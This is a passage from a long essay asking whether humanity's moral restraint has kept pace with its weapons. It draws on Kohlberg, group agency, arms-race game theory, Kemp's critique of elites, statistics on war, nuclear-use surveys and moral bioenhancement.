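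Ord himself helped make the silence less puzzling. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), he, Sandberg and the engineer Eric Drexler showed that multiplying single best guesses is misleading when each guess is very uncertain. Their example used nine such factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. If every factor has its average value of 0.1, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain 100 civilisations. But when they drew the factors at random many times, the galaxy was empty in about 21% of cases, because a few very low factors can make the product tiny. Using realistic ranges based on current scientific knowledge, they found a substantial chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe.

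The search has also barely begun. Jason Wright and colleagues calculated in 2018 that astronomers had examined about as small a fraction of the space of possible radio signals as a hot tub of water is of the Earth's oceans. Self-destruction would have to be almost universal to explain the silence, because a single surviving civilization with a long head start might have spread across the galaxy. AI is an especially poor explanation, since an AI system that killed its makers could build things that astronomers would notice.

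Klotz (2026) points out in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that horseshoe crabs, sharks and cyanobacteria have lasted for at least hundreds of millions of years without general intelligence, while humans already threaten their own survival after about 300,000 years. He suggests that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that creates existential threats to the species that has it. If so, even a wiser humanity would face some danger from the abilities that made it powerful.

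The comparison is not quite fair, because Klotz sets one species against whole groups of related species. Humans belong to the mammals, which have existed for more than 200 million years. Creatures without intelligence can also endanger themselves. More than two billion years ago, cyanobacteria began filling the atmosphere with oxygen, which poisoned many of the microbes around them. Some scientists think the oxygen also removed so much methane, a gas that had kept the planet warm, that most of the Earth froze, endangering the cyanobacteria too. They survived without understanding what they had done, but they could not have chosen to stop.

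## What it would mean for humanity to be morally mature

Unlike cyanobacteria, people can foresee a disaster and decide to stop causing it. But individuals, governments and companies make those decisions, and it is not obvious how humanity as a whole could decide anything, let alone wisely.

Humanity as a whole would be morally mature, roughly, if it could use great power with restraint, foresight and concern for everyone affected. It might be able to do this because most people are morally mature, because it acts as a single agent with a good character, or because its institutions produce restrained decisions whoever runs them. Making individuals more mature would take better upbringing and education, but reliable institutions might work without those improvements.

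### Mature individuals

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg developed the best-known account of how a person's moral judgement matures. For his doctoral thesis in 1958, he asked boys from the Chicago area about moral dilemmas. In the most famous, a man called Heinz can't afford the only drug that might save his dying wife and has to decide whether to steal it. Kohlberg scored the boys on the reasons they gave, not on whether they thought Heinz should steal the drug.

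He sorted these reasons into six stages. At the first, children want to avoid punishment, and at the second they think about what they will get in return. At the third, people want the approval of those close to them, and at the fourth they uphold the laws and duties that hold their society together. At the fifth, they judge the laws themselves by whether they protect everyone's rights and welfare. At the sixth, they follow principles that they would accept whichever side of the dispute they were on.

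Suppose an officer receives a valid order to launch a nuclear missile at a city. At the fourth stage, he would probably obey, because he swore an oath and because armed forces cannot function if officers choose which orders to follow. At the sixth stage, he would ask whether he could accept the order if he lived in the city.

Kohlberg's own results suggest that most people are unlikely ever to reason like that. He and his colleagues re-interviewed 58 of the boys every few years for two decades. As adults, most reasoned at the third or fourth stage. Few reached the fifth and none the sixth, which Kohlberg eventually removed from his scoring manual.

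Critics have questioned whether Kohlberg's scale measures maturity at all. Carol Gilligan, who had worked with him, objected in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that he had built it from interviews with boys. She also argued that it undervalued moral thinking about care and relationships, which she thought was more common among women. Later studies found little difference between men's and women's average scores, but they did not show that justice matters more than care. John Snarey's 1985 review of 45 studies from 27 countries found the lower stages almost everywhere but no sign of the fifth in traditional villages, so the scale may partly measure Western education. Anyone who uses it to judge humanity has to justify rating graduates who design dangerous weapons as more mature than villagers who have none.

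The American psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people usually reach moral verdicts by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards. If so, a leader could give excellent reasons in an interview and still order the weapon. Augusto Blasi reviewed the research in 1980 and found that people who reasoned at higher moral stages tended to behave better, but the connection was modest.

Even a world of sincerely good people could be dangerous. Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, points out that nobody really wants climate change and nobody could cause it alone. He also discusses a view he finds in Plato, that a state is wise if its ruling class is wise. For nuclear weapons, this view is more useful than counting good people, because whether anyone uses the weapons depends far more on the character of nine governments than on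 the average character of eight billion people.

### Humanity as one agent

Ord attributes virtues to humanity itself. In a passage from *The Precipice* that Sandberg quotes, he treats humanity as "a group agent, comprising all of us over all time", which can be more or less prudent, patient and self-disciplined. Elsewhere, Ord illustrates humanity's impatience by comparing a four-year election cycle to about four hours in a person's life. On that scale, even a politician who plans three elections ahead is planning only about half a day ahead.

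Ord (2020), in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, concedes that "humanity is not a coherent agent", since people disagree deeply and compete with one another. He replies that this is true of every group, yet people still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities. But humanity has no equivalent of a company's board, which can settle disagreements and enforce its decisions.

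The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit offer a more exact test of agency in their book *Group Agency* (2011). According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they think an agent needs beliefs or other representations of the world, desires or preferences, and a capacity to process these and act on them. List and Pettit argue that companies, trade unions, governments, churches and universities can meet all three conditions.

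The third requirement is harder to meet than it sounds, because a group can hold inconsistent views even when each of its members is consistent. For example, three blocs of countries might vote on whether to pause work on a new technology.

| | Is the technology nearly dangerous? | If it is, should everyone pause? | Should everyone pause now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc B | Yes | No | No |
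| Bloc C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each bloc's answers are consistent, but majorities believe that the technology is nearly dangerous, that everyone should pause if it is, and that nobody should pause. To act as a single agent, the blocs need a procedure for removing this contradiction. They could vote only on the first two questions and accept what follows, but then all three would have to pause, even though two of them opposed it. Committee members accept such results fairly often, but governments rarely do when they think their security is at stake.

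Humanity comes closest to meeting the condition about beliefs. For example, nearly all the world's governments approve the main summaries of climate science line by line. Humanity has also declared shared aims, such as the development goals that every member of the United Nations adopted in 2015. But it has very little capacity to act on them. The UN Security Council can issue binding orders, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, and all five have nuclear weapons. Sandberg also thinks that humanity has little autonomy because no authority stands above the states, but that it may slowly be gaining more as international discussion and coordination grow.

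Sandberg also considers an argument that humanity can never choose its path, because large-scale history follows laws that individuals cannot affect. A physicist can calculate the pressure of a gas without following any of its molecules, and the Victorian writer Winwood Reade thought something similar was true of people, who were free as individuals but governed by necessity as a species. Sandberg answers with Popper's point that history depends on new ideas, which nobody can predict before someone has them. He adds that small groups sometimes create institutions that affect the whole world, as the delegates at Bretton Woods did in 1944 when they set up the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. This is a good reason to think humanity's future is not fixed, but it doesn't show that humanity can choose that future, because a few people's ideas could change history without humanity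 as a whole having chosen anything.

The philosopher Stephanie Collins accepts that people can have abilities as a group without forming an organisation. Eight strangers on a beach, for example, may be able to lift a boat that none of them could lift alone. But she argues that a very large unorganised group, such as humanity or everyone who emits carbon, cannot have obligations. If she is right, Ord can still ask what people "could accomplish if we act together", but not what responsibilities humanity has. Responsibilities would instead belong to particular people, companies and governments, and might include a duty to build organisations that can act for everyone.

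Ord allows for a more modest position, in which civilisational virtues might be only a useful way to diagnose humanity's weaknesses. Similarly, a historian can call the 1920s reckless without believing that the decade made decisions. But a diagnosis of impatience is useful only if it leads to a cause that someone can change, such as the length of an election cycle.

### Restraint without goodwill

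Immanuel Kant claimed in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that even a nation of devils could set up a working state if they were intelligent. Each would want to exempt himself from the laws, but well-designed laws would set their selfish aims against one another, so they would behave in public as though they had no bad intentions. On this view, humanity would be mature if its institutions reliably prevented disaster, however selfish or frightened the people in them were.

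The firing rule on the submarine B-59 worked partly in this way. Suppose each officer independently has an even chance of agreeing to fire in a crisis. The chance of firing is one in four if two officers must agree, and one in eight if three must. The third officer halves the danger even though he is no wiser than the others. Real officers are less independent than this because they share the same fears and can hear one another, and requiring more of them to agree does not help if they are all willing to fire.

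Institutions can also change what people ask for. In Foreign Affairs in 2022, the philosopher William MacAskill described an experiment in the Japanese town of Yahaba. Before a debate on town policy, half the participants put on ceremonial robes and imagined they were from the future, representing the residents' grandchildren. Their priorities differed sharply from those of the other participants, and they proposed more than half of the measures that both groups could agree on. The exercise did not require anyone to improve their character first. But unlike most countries deciding whether to build a weapon, Yahaba had no rival that might take advantage of its patience.

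Some philosophers would deny that institutions like these make anyone morally mature. In ordinary ethics, a virtuous person does the right thing for the right reasons, and Sandberg thinks the same standard should apply to civilisations. He notes that a tyranny can be peaceful, and so can a world in which two sides each fear destruction by the other, but neither is peaceful for good reasons. Kant's devils would fail Sandberg's test. For survival alone, restraint out of fear is as good as restraint out of kindness while it lasts. But it may not last as long, because people who obey a rule only to avoid a penalty will look for ways around it, and somebody has to care enough about the rule to keep enforcing it.

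### Moral progress and survival

Not all moral progress makes humanity safer. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell describe its different kinds in detail. People can follow more faithfully the rules they already accept, or develop better motives, concepts and reasoning. They can come to see that something they had accepted is wrong, such as a husband's use of force against his wife, or that something they had condemned is harmless, such as lending money at interest. Buchanan and Powell are most interested in what they call inclusivity, the extension of moral concern to animals and to people previously excluded because of their race, sex or nationality.

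Keeping rules more faithfully directly affects humanity's survival, because a treaty is useless if governments break it whenever they can. Learning to see a familiar practice as wrong does too. Leaders who thought it wrong to gamble with other countries' lives would hesitate before testing a device that might harm the whole world, even if the odds looked good. Inclusivity helps if it extends to foreigners and later generations, who would suffer much of the harm. Other moral changes, such as coming to tolerate moneylending, do little to prevent a nuclear war.

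A society can make great moral progress without reducing existential risk, and the risk can even grow at the same time. Between 1955 and 1967, while the civil rights movement won its main legal victories, the American nuclear arsenal grew from about 2,400 warheads to more than 31,000. Extending equal rights to more of their fellow citizens did not require Americans to trust the Soviet Union.

Buchanan and Powell also think that people evolved to adjust their morality to their surroundings, and become more hostile to outsiders when they see signs of disease, scarcity or attack. Inclusive morality therefore spreads mostly in places that are already fairly safe and prosperous. If this is right, moral progress is least dependable in emergencies such as a pandemic or a food crisis, when people most need to cooperate. Institutions built in calmer times might carry people through such a period,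 as long as frightened voters and leaders did not dismantle them.

### Two states and a weapon

A simple example from game theory shows how motives and institutions can have the same effect. Two states, A and B, must each decide whether to race to build a dangerous weapon or hold back. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for each state.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
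| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If A cares only about itself, it does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 3 by holding back. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off.

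Now suppose that each state also cares about the other. It values an outcome at its own payoff plus *a* times the other's payoff, so *a* is 0 for a wholly selfish state and 1 for a state that cares about both equally. If B restrains, A will prefer to restrain when

3 + 3*a* > 4 + *a*

and if B races, A will prefer to restrain when

1 + 4*a* > 2 + 2*a*

Both conditions simplify to *a* > 0.5, so each state would have to care about its rival more than half as much as it cares about itself. This is a demanding requirement for a defence ministry.

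The alternative is to leave the states selfish and make racing more costly. With a penalty of *p* on any state that races, A will restrain if 3 > 4 − *p* when B restrains, and if 1 > 2 − *p* when B races. Any penalty above 1 satisfies both. Combining the two approaches, restraint is the better choice whenever

2*a* + *p* > 1

A state with *a* = 0.25 would need a penalty only slightly above 0.5. Moderate goodwill and a moderate penalty can therefore be enough together when neither would be enough alone.

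Knowledge can also help. Suppose the payoffs leave out a danger that neither government has noticed, and each state that races exposes both to a risk worth *k*. A selfish state that learns this will hold back if *k* is more than 1, because racing would harm it more than it helped. Leaders who understood the danger well enough might hold back without sympathy or penalties. But they would still race if they thought the risk to themselves was small, however large it was for everyone else.

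Each remedy has a weakness. Goodwill works only if both sides have it. If A has *a* = 0.6 and B has *a* = 0, A will restrain, B will race, and A will get 1, its worst outcome. A's leaders may therefore refuse to rely on B's goodwill even if it is real, because they cannot verify it. A penalty avoids this problem but requires someone to detect racing and punish it. If inspectors catch only a quarter of violations, the penalty has to be more than 4 to have the same effect, and no world government exists to impose it.

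### Who creates the danger

Luke Kemp, who worked on *Climate Endgame* and *Democratising Risk*, argues that talk of humanity's immaturity blames everyone for what a few have done. In the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he says that a very small number of rich and secretive groups, including arms makers, technology companies and the fossil fuel industry, produce nuclear weapons, AI and climate change. "It is not about human nature," he adds. CSER, the Cambridge existential risk research centre where he has worked, quotes an earlier article in which he traced these dangers to "secretive, unchecked, power".

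Kemp gives this argument a history in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). Wismayer explains in *Humanity's Endgame* that Kemp uses "Goliath" instead of "civilisation" for societies in which one group dominates the rest through violence. Kemp thinks these societies grew where rulers could seize stored goods such as grain, control the best weapons and stop their subjects from leaving. He believes such hierarchies tend to promote unusually ruthless, self-admiring and manipulative people.

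Kemp argues that violence on this scale is not simply human nature. He cites a 2013 survey of almost 3,000 skeletons from more than 400 Stone Age sites, in which two anthropologists found only one case of mass conflict. The finding is suggestive, but a survey averaging about seven skeletons per site could easily miss many raids.

Kemp's claim about who creates the danger is convincing for nuclear weapons, which only nine states have, and for the most advanced AI, which a handful of companies build. It is less convincing for climate change. Researchers have traced about 80% of recent carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement to 57 companies and states, but most of those emissions come from fuel that other people bought and burned.

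If Kemp is right about the kind of people who rise to the top, the race between the two states becomes harder to stop. A ruler who enjoys a rival's losses has a negative *a*. With *a* = −0.5, the penalty for racing has to be more than 2 to deter the ruler, twice what a merely selfish ruler would need. Replacing such rulers would make the race easier to stop, but a merely selfish state would still do better by racing. Kemp's history includes similar races between city-states. He thinks that when one became aggressive, its neighbours often turned to strongmen of their own for protection.

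Cremer and Kemp make a related objection to the researchers who warn about existential risk. Ord writes that if "we" steer humanity to safety, "we will have time to think" about what sort of future to pursue. Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" are. They describe the field as an elite, meaning a group with decision-making power that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. Much of its money has come from technology billionaires, and its leading institutions are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco area. In the 2024 version, they add that the field's dominant approach suits the interests of elites who are contributing to the risk.

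People with different values will disagree about which decisions are mature, just as they disagree about whether a permanent halt in technology would be a disaster. Cremer and Kemp doubt Ord's hope that humanity can reduce all existential risks first and choose between such values later. They accept that most people would agree on avoiding extinction, so it is possible to judge how well humanity restrains itself from risking extinction without first agreeing on an ideal future. Judging its restraint about some of the other outcomes that Ord counts as catastrophes would require that agreement.

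The best reply to Kemp is that even if only a few people create the danger, it takes many to stop them. Voters, workers, courts and other governments would have to act together against groups that are richer and better organised than they are. This is another collective action problem, because each person who resists makes a sacrifice while everyone shares the benefit. Cremer and Kemp point to the 1976 treaty banning weather warfare as a case where governments restrained a technology together. Humanity might then be immature less because ordinary people are wicked than because they are unable to control the powerful.

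Kemp's remedies also depend on collective action. According to Wismayer, he wants to make companies and states pay for the damage they cause, cap personal wealth at $10 million, and have juries of randomly chosen citizens make important decisions after hearing from experts. He also ends the book by asking readers to behave decently. Kemp is almost certain that a jury of 100 Americans would have refused to allow the first atomic test in 1945 because of the worry that it might ignite the atmosphere. He may be right, but in a Gallup poll that August, 85% of Americans approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities. A jury that had heard from the physicists might have thought differently. But it would still have represented only Americans, even though igniting the atmosphere would have killed everyone.

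The few may also become many. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) gives the example of a world of 10 billion people in which 500 have a button that would destroy civilisation. If each has a 1% chance of pressing it by accident in any decade, the chance that at least one of them will is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99%

None of the 500 has to be ruthless or greedy for the danger to exist. If each became a hundred times more careful, the risk would fall to about 5% per decade. Taking the button away from all but five of them would reduce the risk by the same amount without making anyone more careful.

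## Whether morality has in fact fallen behind

Making 500 people a hundred times more careful would be a great moral improvement. The argument that morality must keep pace with technology depends on the assumption that such improvements come more slowly than new weapons. Popper had answered Russell that people are good but rather stupid, and he thought Russell had misread the history of his own century on the pace of moral improvement.

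### Popper's reply to Russell

In a 1956 lecture reprinted in *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) blamed the main troubles of the age on misguided moral enthusiasm rather than on wickedness, as he took Russell to be doing. Hitler and Stalin may have been wicked, but he thought most of their followers joined them because they appealed to a kind of morality and demanded sacrifices for it. One of his examples was the Bishop of Bradford, who in a 1942 pamphlet sincerely condemned Western society as the work of the devil while supporting Stalin's society.

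Popper found this hopeful, because good people who are not very clever are usually eager to learn. He also thought the Western democracies had almost abolished poverty, mass unemployment and cruel punishments. He added that no democratic government since the Boer War of 1899–1902 had been able to wage a war of aggression, because its people would not have united behind it.

Some of this was too optimistic even then. Popper said that racial discrimination had diminished beyond the hopes of the most hopeful, at a time when black residents of Montgomery were still boycotting segregated buses. Soon after the lecture, Britain and France attacked Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal. Popper added a note claiming that this "sad history" supported him. The attack divided Britain and failed within days, largely because of American pressure. But democratic governments had started it, so it supports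 at most the weaker claim that such wars have become hard for democracies to sustain.

Popper's reply only partly answers Russell. By stupidity he meant a failure to criticise one's own moral beliefs, and Russell's idea of wisdom already included judging which aims are worth pursuing. Both men therefore thought people were worse at judging how to use power than at creating it. They disagreed about whether a fanatical nationalist is wicked or mistaken, which affects the remedy but not whether this gap exists. Popper was also describing only what he called the free world, which excluded the Soviet Union and its nuclear weapons.

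Popper's best evidence is that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building a hydrogen bomb. Around 1950, he recalled, even Russell advocated such an attack. Popper thought Russell was right "from a purely rational point of view", and that the United States held back because aggression had become morally impossible. American leaders also had practical reasons for restraint, since the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe. But if conscience played even a modest part, it guided them better than Russell's calculation would have, because a preventive war would certainly have killed a great many people, and the nuclear war it was meant to prevent has not happened.

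### Comparing weapons with morals

Neither Popper, who counted social reforms, nor Russell, who counted bombs, had a way of comparing the two. Between 1945 and 1961, the record for the most powerful bomb exploded rose from the equivalent of about 20,000 tonnes of TNT to about 50 million, a 2,500-fold increase. The psychologist Steven Pinker estimates in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that European murder rates have fallen between tenfold and fiftyfold since the late Middle Ages. These figures don't show that morality has fallen behind, because they measure different things, and a country could halve its murder rate without becoming any less likely to start a war.

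One way to put power and restraint on the same scale is to look at the harm people should expect:

expected deaths per year = yearly chance of a disaster × deaths if it happens

More powerful weapons increase the harm an attack would do, while better motives or institutions can make an attack less likely. Humanity keeps pace if the likelihood of an attack multiplied by its harm does not grow.

According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller counted about two systemic wars (wars that engulf the international system) per century over the past five centuries, which implies a chance of about 2% a year. The Second World War killed about 73 million people. In Xia and colleagues' simulation, a nuclear war between the United States and Russia starved more than 5 billion, about 70 times as many. If the next systemic war killed that many people, its yearly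 chance would have to fall from 2% to about 1 in 3,400 to keep expected deaths level. If deaths are measured as a share of the world's population, the chance would have to fall to about 1 in 1,000.

Nobody could confirm a rate this low from experience. If the chance of a systemic war were 2% a year, the chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without one would be 0.98^81, or about 19%, so the absence of such a war is only weak evidence that the rate has fallen at all. Braumoeller calculated that it would take about 150 years of such peace to establish a trend. By the rule of three, a rule of thumb for events that have not happened, it would take roughly 10,000 years without a systemic war to show that the yearly chance is below 1 in 3,400.

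The historical record therefore cannot show whether restraint has kept pace with weapons, but it can show whether restraint is improving. Two practical measures are how states in conflict behave when they could do great harm, and how much people will give up for strangers and later generations.

### Whether war is declining

Pinker argues that violence of nearly every kind has declined, from murder and torture to war. His case is strong for violence within societies, but his case for war depends heavily on what historians call the long peace, the period since 1945 without a third world war.

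People have drawn this conclusion too early before. In *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, the statistician Pasquale Cirillo quotes the historian Henry Buckle, who wrote in 1858, 56 years before the First World War began, that the decline of war "must be evident, even to the most hasty reader of European history".

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, explained why a few quiet decades are such poor evidence. They collected 565 conflicts since AD 1 that had each killed more than 3,000 people. Among the larger ones, the share that killed more than *x* people falls roughly in proportion to

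*x*^(−2/3)

A war ten times as deadly is therefore only about 4.6 times as rare. A few enormous wars account for most of the deaths, and whether a period looks peaceful depends mostly on whether it happens to contain one of them. Wars that killed at least 5 million people came about 93 years apart on average. If they occur at random at that rate, the chance of 60 years without one is

e^(−60/93) ≈ 52%

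Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in the number of large wars over the past 500 years. They say this refutes the long peace, but elsewhere they say, more accurately, that the data are not evidence for or against a lasting change.

The answer also depends on how researchers count the dead. Pinker adjusts for population because the same number of deaths is a larger share of a smaller population. Historians' middle estimate for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China is 13 million deaths. Scaled to the 2015 world population, that is about 390 million, compared with about 230 million for the Second World War. But the estimate comes partly from a drop in the tax census, which may have occurred because fewer officials were left to count people. Cirillo and Taleb think the true figure could be ten times lower, in which case the rebellion was far less deadly than the Second World War with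 or without the population adjustment.

Braumoeller tested the decline more directly in *Only the Dead* (2019). Because the number of countries has grown, creating more opportunities for war, he divided the number of conflicts that states started by the number they could have started. To test whether this rate had changed in a given year, he compared the rates before and after it, then shuffled the data thousands of times to see how often chance alone would produce as large a difference. Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) quotes his finding that, excluding the world wars, the median rate quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half.

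Braumoeller told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that he had wanted Pinker to be right. He had tested three meanings of "decline of war" and found a decline in only one, at the end of the Cold War. *Trends in International Warfare*, a summary of the project, reports that extremely lethal wars are no less likely today than in the 1930s.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), by the computer scientist Aaron Clauset, simulated many histories in which the underlying risk of war never changes. Five large wars occurred between 1940 and 2003, about one every 13 years, and such a run was not unusual in the simulations. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) reports an objection from Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat, who said that Clauset could not conclude that nothing had changed without directly comparing the periods before and after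 the Second World War. They have a point, because with so few large wars, a real improvement could easily go undetected. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020), which analysed wars from 1816 to 2007, also left the matter open, but found no sign that things had become worse.

Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, largely accepted Braumoeller's conclusion. Reiter's own team had found several wars since 1945 that the standard data set had missed. But he also offered some evidence for Pinker's view. Apart from the undeclared conflict between Russia and Ukraine, the world had gone 17 years without a war between states, the longest such period since before Napoleon. After he published this in July 2020, Armenia and Azerbaijan went to war that September, and Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

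Even a clear fall in battle deaths would not prove that people had become more peaceful. Braumoeller cites the political scientist Tanisha Fazal, who points out that medicine now saves many wounded soldiers who would once have died. Braumoeller found no decline in deaths despite these medical improvements, which suggested to him that armies might be trying to kill more people than before.

Public opposition to war does not necessarily prevent it. Braumoeller says that such opposition peaked between the world wars, and that it may have made Hitler's rise easier by leaving other countries less willing to resist him. Popper made a similar point about Britain, where public opinion stopped the government from acting when German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936. Goodwill on one side can be dangerous when the other side lacks it, as in the race between two states.

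### The norm against nuclear weapons

States' record with nuclear weapons looks better. Governments built about 125,000 nuclear warheads in the seven decades after 1945, and the number of countries that have them grew from one to nine, yet no country has used one in war since Nagasaki. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that deterrence cannot fully explain this. The United States fought in Korea, in Vietnam and against Iraq in 1991 without using nuclear weapons, although none of its opponents had any. She concludes from government records and officials' recollections that a growing belief that such weapons were unacceptable helped restrain American leaders.

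If there is a taboo against using nuclear weapons, ordinary Americans do not seem to feel it strongly. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave respondents an invented news story about al-Qaeda building a nuclear weapon in Syria. The United States could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear weapons, and the researchers varied how likely each was to work. When the chances were equal, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. Most opponents of the nuclear strike seemed to worry mainly that it would set a precedent for other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. That is a sensible reason, but people who felt a true taboo would not have considered the option at all.

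Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, created a modern version of President Truman's choice in 1945. In their mock article, Iran responded to sanctions by attacking an American aircraft carrier and killing 2,403 people (The National Interest, *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*). That was also the death toll at Pearl Harbor, though the mock article did not mention it. The United States could continue a ground war that would kill about 20,000 of its soldiers, or try to end the war by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city.

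About 60% of respondents approved of a bombing that would kill 100,000 civilians, Sagan said in a talk reported by The Harvard Crimson (2017). Almost as many approved when the toll was 2 million. Support was higher among Republicans, older people and those who favoured the death penalty for murderers, according to Stanford News (2017). Fewer respondents approved in a version that included an equally effective diplomatic solution. So most respondents were willing, though not eager, to kill civilians to save a much smaller number of American soldiers.

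Americans' approval of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki has fallen sharply since 1945, which may not reflect moral progress. Americans might have come to value foreign civilians more, but Japan has also become a close ally, and the war is no longer a recent memory. When Sagan and Valentino asked about a current enemy instead, much of the earlier support for such bombing returned.

Later research complicates these findings but does not overturn them. In 2022, Dill, Sagan and Valentino reported that nuclear strikes also had considerable support in Britain, France and Israel. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes online experiments that began in 2019 and used variations of the Iran story. It concludes that people have no general approach to nuclear weapons, and that their choices depend on the context, how they think and their personal quirks. It warns against assuming that leaders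 in a deep crisis would behave predictably or avoid using nuclear weapons.

There are good reasons not to treat these surveys as forecasts. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) complain that they rely on fictitious scenarios with no real political stakes. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* notes that the fictional military chiefs in the Iran story gave no advice, whereas real officials would probably speak out against a nuclear strike. Officials also seem more cautious than the public. The political scientist Reid Pauly found that the experienced officials and experts who played American war games during the Cold War were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in the journal *International Organization*, calls the survey evidence impressive but contested, and criticises the theory behind it.

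Judged by their conduct, states have done better with nuclear weapons since 1945 than they did in August of that year. The surveys suggest that this restraint comes less from public sympathy for foreigners than from officials' caution and the fear of what other countries might do.

### Strangers and later generations

People have long believed that morality is getting worse. In *The illusion of moral decline* (2023), the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert examined surveys of more than 570,000 people in 60 countries, some dating back to 1949. On more than four-fifths of the questions, most respondents said that morality had declined. If it had, ratings of people's current behaviour should have fallen over the decades, but Mastroianni and Gilbert found almost no change in other surveys, in which more than 4 million people had described how kind, honest or respectful people were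 at the time. They suspect that the illusion arises because people notice bad behaviour more than good, and because the feelings attached to bad memories fade faster than those attached to good ones.

The flat ratings are good evidence against moral decline but not against a moral lag. If everyday decency has stayed the same while weapons have become far more powerful, the gap between morality and technology has grown. The ratings could also hide an improvement, since people who come to expect better behaviour may rate the same conduct more harshly.

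Experiments avoid that problem because researchers can record what people do with real rewards at stake. Yuan and colleagues (2022) combined 511 American studies from 1956 to 2017 in which strangers could either cooperate or profit at one another's expense. Cooperation rose slightly over that period. But the sacrifices were usually a few dollars or less, and many of the participants were students, so the finding is weak evidence of what voters would give up to make the world safer.

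People's willingness to make larger sacrifices for others has not steadily improved. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it almost 2% of its national income a year for 60 years after 1807. In 2024 the main Western donor countries and their partners gave about 0.33% of their national income in foreign aid, down from around 0.5% in the early 1960s. The comparison is a little unfair, because Britain was trying to end an evil it had profited from, and modern countries are so much richer that their aid is worth far more in total. But share of income is a more relevant measure of willingness to sacrifice, and by that measure Britain's campaign remains the best example.

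In a survey of about 130,000 people in 125 countries, published by Andre and colleagues in 2024, 69% said they would give 1% of their income every month to fight global warming. Respondents guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would. Saying yes didn't commit anyone to giving, so the share who would actually give is probably lower than 69%. But if people underestimate one another, some of the apparent lack of goodwill may come from not knowing what others are willing to do, which is much easier to fix.

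Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested how people think about later generations in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), using a version of Parfit's example. Across several experiments, about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States compared a world without a catastrophe, one in which a catastrophe killed 80% of people, and one in which it killed everyone. Most agreed that extinction was the worst outcome, but only about a quarter shared Parfit's view that the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80%.

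That answer is not necessarily a moral failing. Four times as many people die in the first step as in the second, and some philosophers deny that later generations are harmed by never existing. But the participants were not applying such a view consistently. Nearly half thought the second step was worse when the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. Most thought so when the researchers told them that humanity would otherwise have a long and extremely good future.

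The researchers concluded that people tend to focus on the immediate deaths and overlook what comes afterwards. Nobody asked the same questions in 1924, so the results cannot show whether concern for later generations has grown since then. But they suggest that many people already have some of the concern Russell wanted schools to teach, and that a short description of the future can bring it out, at least in a survey.

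## Whether better motives would be enough

Reading a short description of the future may change a person's priorities for a few minutes. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu concluded that humanity needs something much stronger. In a 2008 paper and in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they called for research into moral bioenhancement, which would use drugs, genetic selection or other biological methods to improve moral motivation. Their proposal raises the separate questions of whether anyone can improve people's motives this way and whether better motives would prevent a catastrophe.

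### The case for changing human nature

Persson and Savulescu's argument starts from the claim that it is easier to harm people than to help them. As they explain in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2013), most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save that many. Saving lives requires being there when something threatens them and being able to stop it, while killing only requires removing one of the many things a life depends on. A superpower might even be able to cause what they call Ultimate Harm, making worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever, but nobody could guarantee that such life will continue for ever.

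The British philosopher John Harris, one of their most persistent critics, called this claim "manifestly absurd". He argued that a permanent measure such as smallpox vaccination probably saves at least as many people as the disease once killed. They replied that eradicating smallpox took a ten-year campaign in every affected country, whereas terrorists who released a modified virus at major airports could start a global epidemic much faster. Harris has a point about the totals, since the end of smallpox keeps saving lives every year. But the argument for moral bioenhancement depends only on the difference in speed, because a fast enough disaster could be over before anyone responded.

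Persson and Savulescu add that technology increases the harm one person can do. In the mid-twentieth century, a few states gained weapons that might destroy the world. Persson and Savulescu expect perhaps millions of people to gain similar power this century through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism.

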